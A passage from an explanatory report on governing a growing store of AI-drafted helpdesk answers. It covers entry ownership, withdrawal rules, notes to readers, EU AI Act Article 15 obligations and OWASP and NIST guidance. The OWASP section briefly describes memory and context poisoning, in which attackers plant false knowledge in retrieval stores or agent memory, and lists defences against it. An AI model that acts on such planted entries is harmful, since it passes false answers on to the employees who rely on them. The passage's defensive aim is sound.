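There is no known safe level for any of these shares. Answers can be accurate even when a share is high, so a rise is a reason to take the random sample sooner, not proof that the store is getting worse. Yu and colleagues also suggest screening documents before they enter the index and flagging those that read fluently but cite few sources.

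### Who owns an entry and who may withdraw it

An audit is of little use if nobody has to act on the results. Each entry should have an owner, and the best choice is usually the team responsible for the original source. For the helpdesk's parental leave entries, that is the team that maintains the staff handbook's leave section. It hears about changes in the law early and can fix the handbook and the entry together. The officer who approved the draft is a weaker choice because she may change jobs or be inclined to defend her decision.

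The owner sets the expiry date, receives alerts when the source changes, and decides what the corrected answer should contain. Someone else should carry out the audits.

Any officer who reasonably doubts an entry should be able to withdraw it at once, without proving it wrong or asking the owner. Withdrawing a correct entry means someone has to check a fresh draft each time the question comes up, which takes about six minutes. If a wrong answer wastes an hour of an employee's time, withdrawing the entry is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10%.

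Restoring an entry should be harder than withdrawing it. The owner, or someone the owner names, should first compare the entry with its original source and record the check. The same rule can apply to software, which may withdraw an entry when its source changes but may not restore it.

### What to tell the reader

The person who receives a stored answer should be able to judge how far to trust it. A short note under the parental leave answer could read:

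"AI-drafted. A benefits officer last checked this against GOV.UK on 3 September 2026. It applies to employees in Great Britain."

The note should link to the GOV.UK page and offer a way to report a problem. It must give the date someone last checked the answer against an original source, not the date the system saved the wording. The word "Verified" would be a poor substitute because it omits what was checked and when.

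Such a note won't catch most errors, because few employees will open the link, and a reassuring note may discourage them from opening it. It mainly helps someone who already doubts the answer or is about to make an expensive decision.

### Binding rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*).

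This duty covers only high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that these include AI in products such as medical devices, and systems that pose significant risks in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The category includes a system that ranks job applicants, but probably not a helpdesk that answers questions about leave.

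An organisation may be responsible for an AI system even if another company made the underlying model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool to filter CVs. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's legal duties.

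Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, but the EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets them:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

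The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15(4). For a system already in use on the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Does a growing store count as learning?

The Act doesn't settle whether a fixed model with a growing answer base "continues to learn". Nolte and colleagues read the feedback-loop duty as applying to models that keep updating their parameters, and adding answers to the base doesn't update them. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 similarly defines continuous learning as "incremental training" during operation, as quoted in AKIT's Estonian glossary entry *continuous learning (1)*. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) lists a "learning-and-memory myth" among the recurring mistakes in legal definitions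 of AI agents, since storing information leaves the model itself unchanged.

On the other hand, Article 15(4) refers to systems, not models, and Nolte and colleagues note that a system can include databases. Write-back also closely fits the description of outputs that influence later inputs. Some engineers use "learn" in this broader sense too. *Learning on the Job*, for example, describes a fixed model with an external memory as a system that learns without changes to its weights.

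The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, but the distinction may not matter much in practice. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that this may require providers to address loops around fixed models. Article 15(4) also requires resilience to errors within the system generally. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, which is hard to do honestly without auditing a store that changes every week.

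Even if the loop rule applies, it concerns "biased" outputs, and not every error is a bias. A wrong phone number probably isn't one, but an answer that leaves out an exception for parents of disabled children is more likely to count as one, because the error affects a particular group.

It is also unclear when adding entries counts as changing the system. CERRE describes a hospital where an update to one AI system shifts the risk scores that other systems rely on, so their performance may decline even though nobody has changed them. Thousands of small additions to a store could similarly alter a system's behaviour, even if none of them looks like a redesign. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 15, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring systems after release.

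According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems released before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The marks show that AI produced a text but don't record when someone last checked it.

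### Advice from NIST and OWASP

Osmond and Jego report that the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no separate definition for agents and relies on testing and evaluation throughout a system's lifecycle. Following that approach for an answer base means retesting as the store grows, even if the model stays the same.

Osmond and Jego object that such tests can't validate an agent that takes different steps each time, because the tests compare a fixed output with a known baseline. This problem is serious for agent memory, where one stored note can affect many later actions, but less serious for a helpdesk, because an officer can compare each answer with a page of guidance.

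OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, publishes more specific advice. OWASP (2025) describes its generative AI project as an open-source expert community, so its lists of risks aren't law either. Its list for AI agents includes "Memory and Context Poisoning", which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises as attackers planting false knowledge in RAG stores, memory or context windows. A co-lead of the entry writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the central problem is an agent carrying untrusted input forward.

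PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by a company that sells protection against such attacks, includes the gradual drift that many small alterations can cause. It recommends these defences:

- checking content before it enters memory
- separating memory by user and by customer organisation
- scoring entries by provenance
- letting unverified entries decay
- having people review high-risk retrievals.

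The "Misinformation" entry in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications is closer to the helpdesk's problem. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the entry as covering wrong output that people or other systems act on as fact. This can happen without an attacker.

Most of the defences against poisoning would also limit honest mistakes. Letting unverified entries decay, for example, is close to giving them an expiry date. But a filter for hidden instructions would not flag the parental leave entry, and separating memory by user would defeat the purpose of a shared store. A helpdesk would do better to restrict who can add entries and to keep answers containing personal details out of the store.
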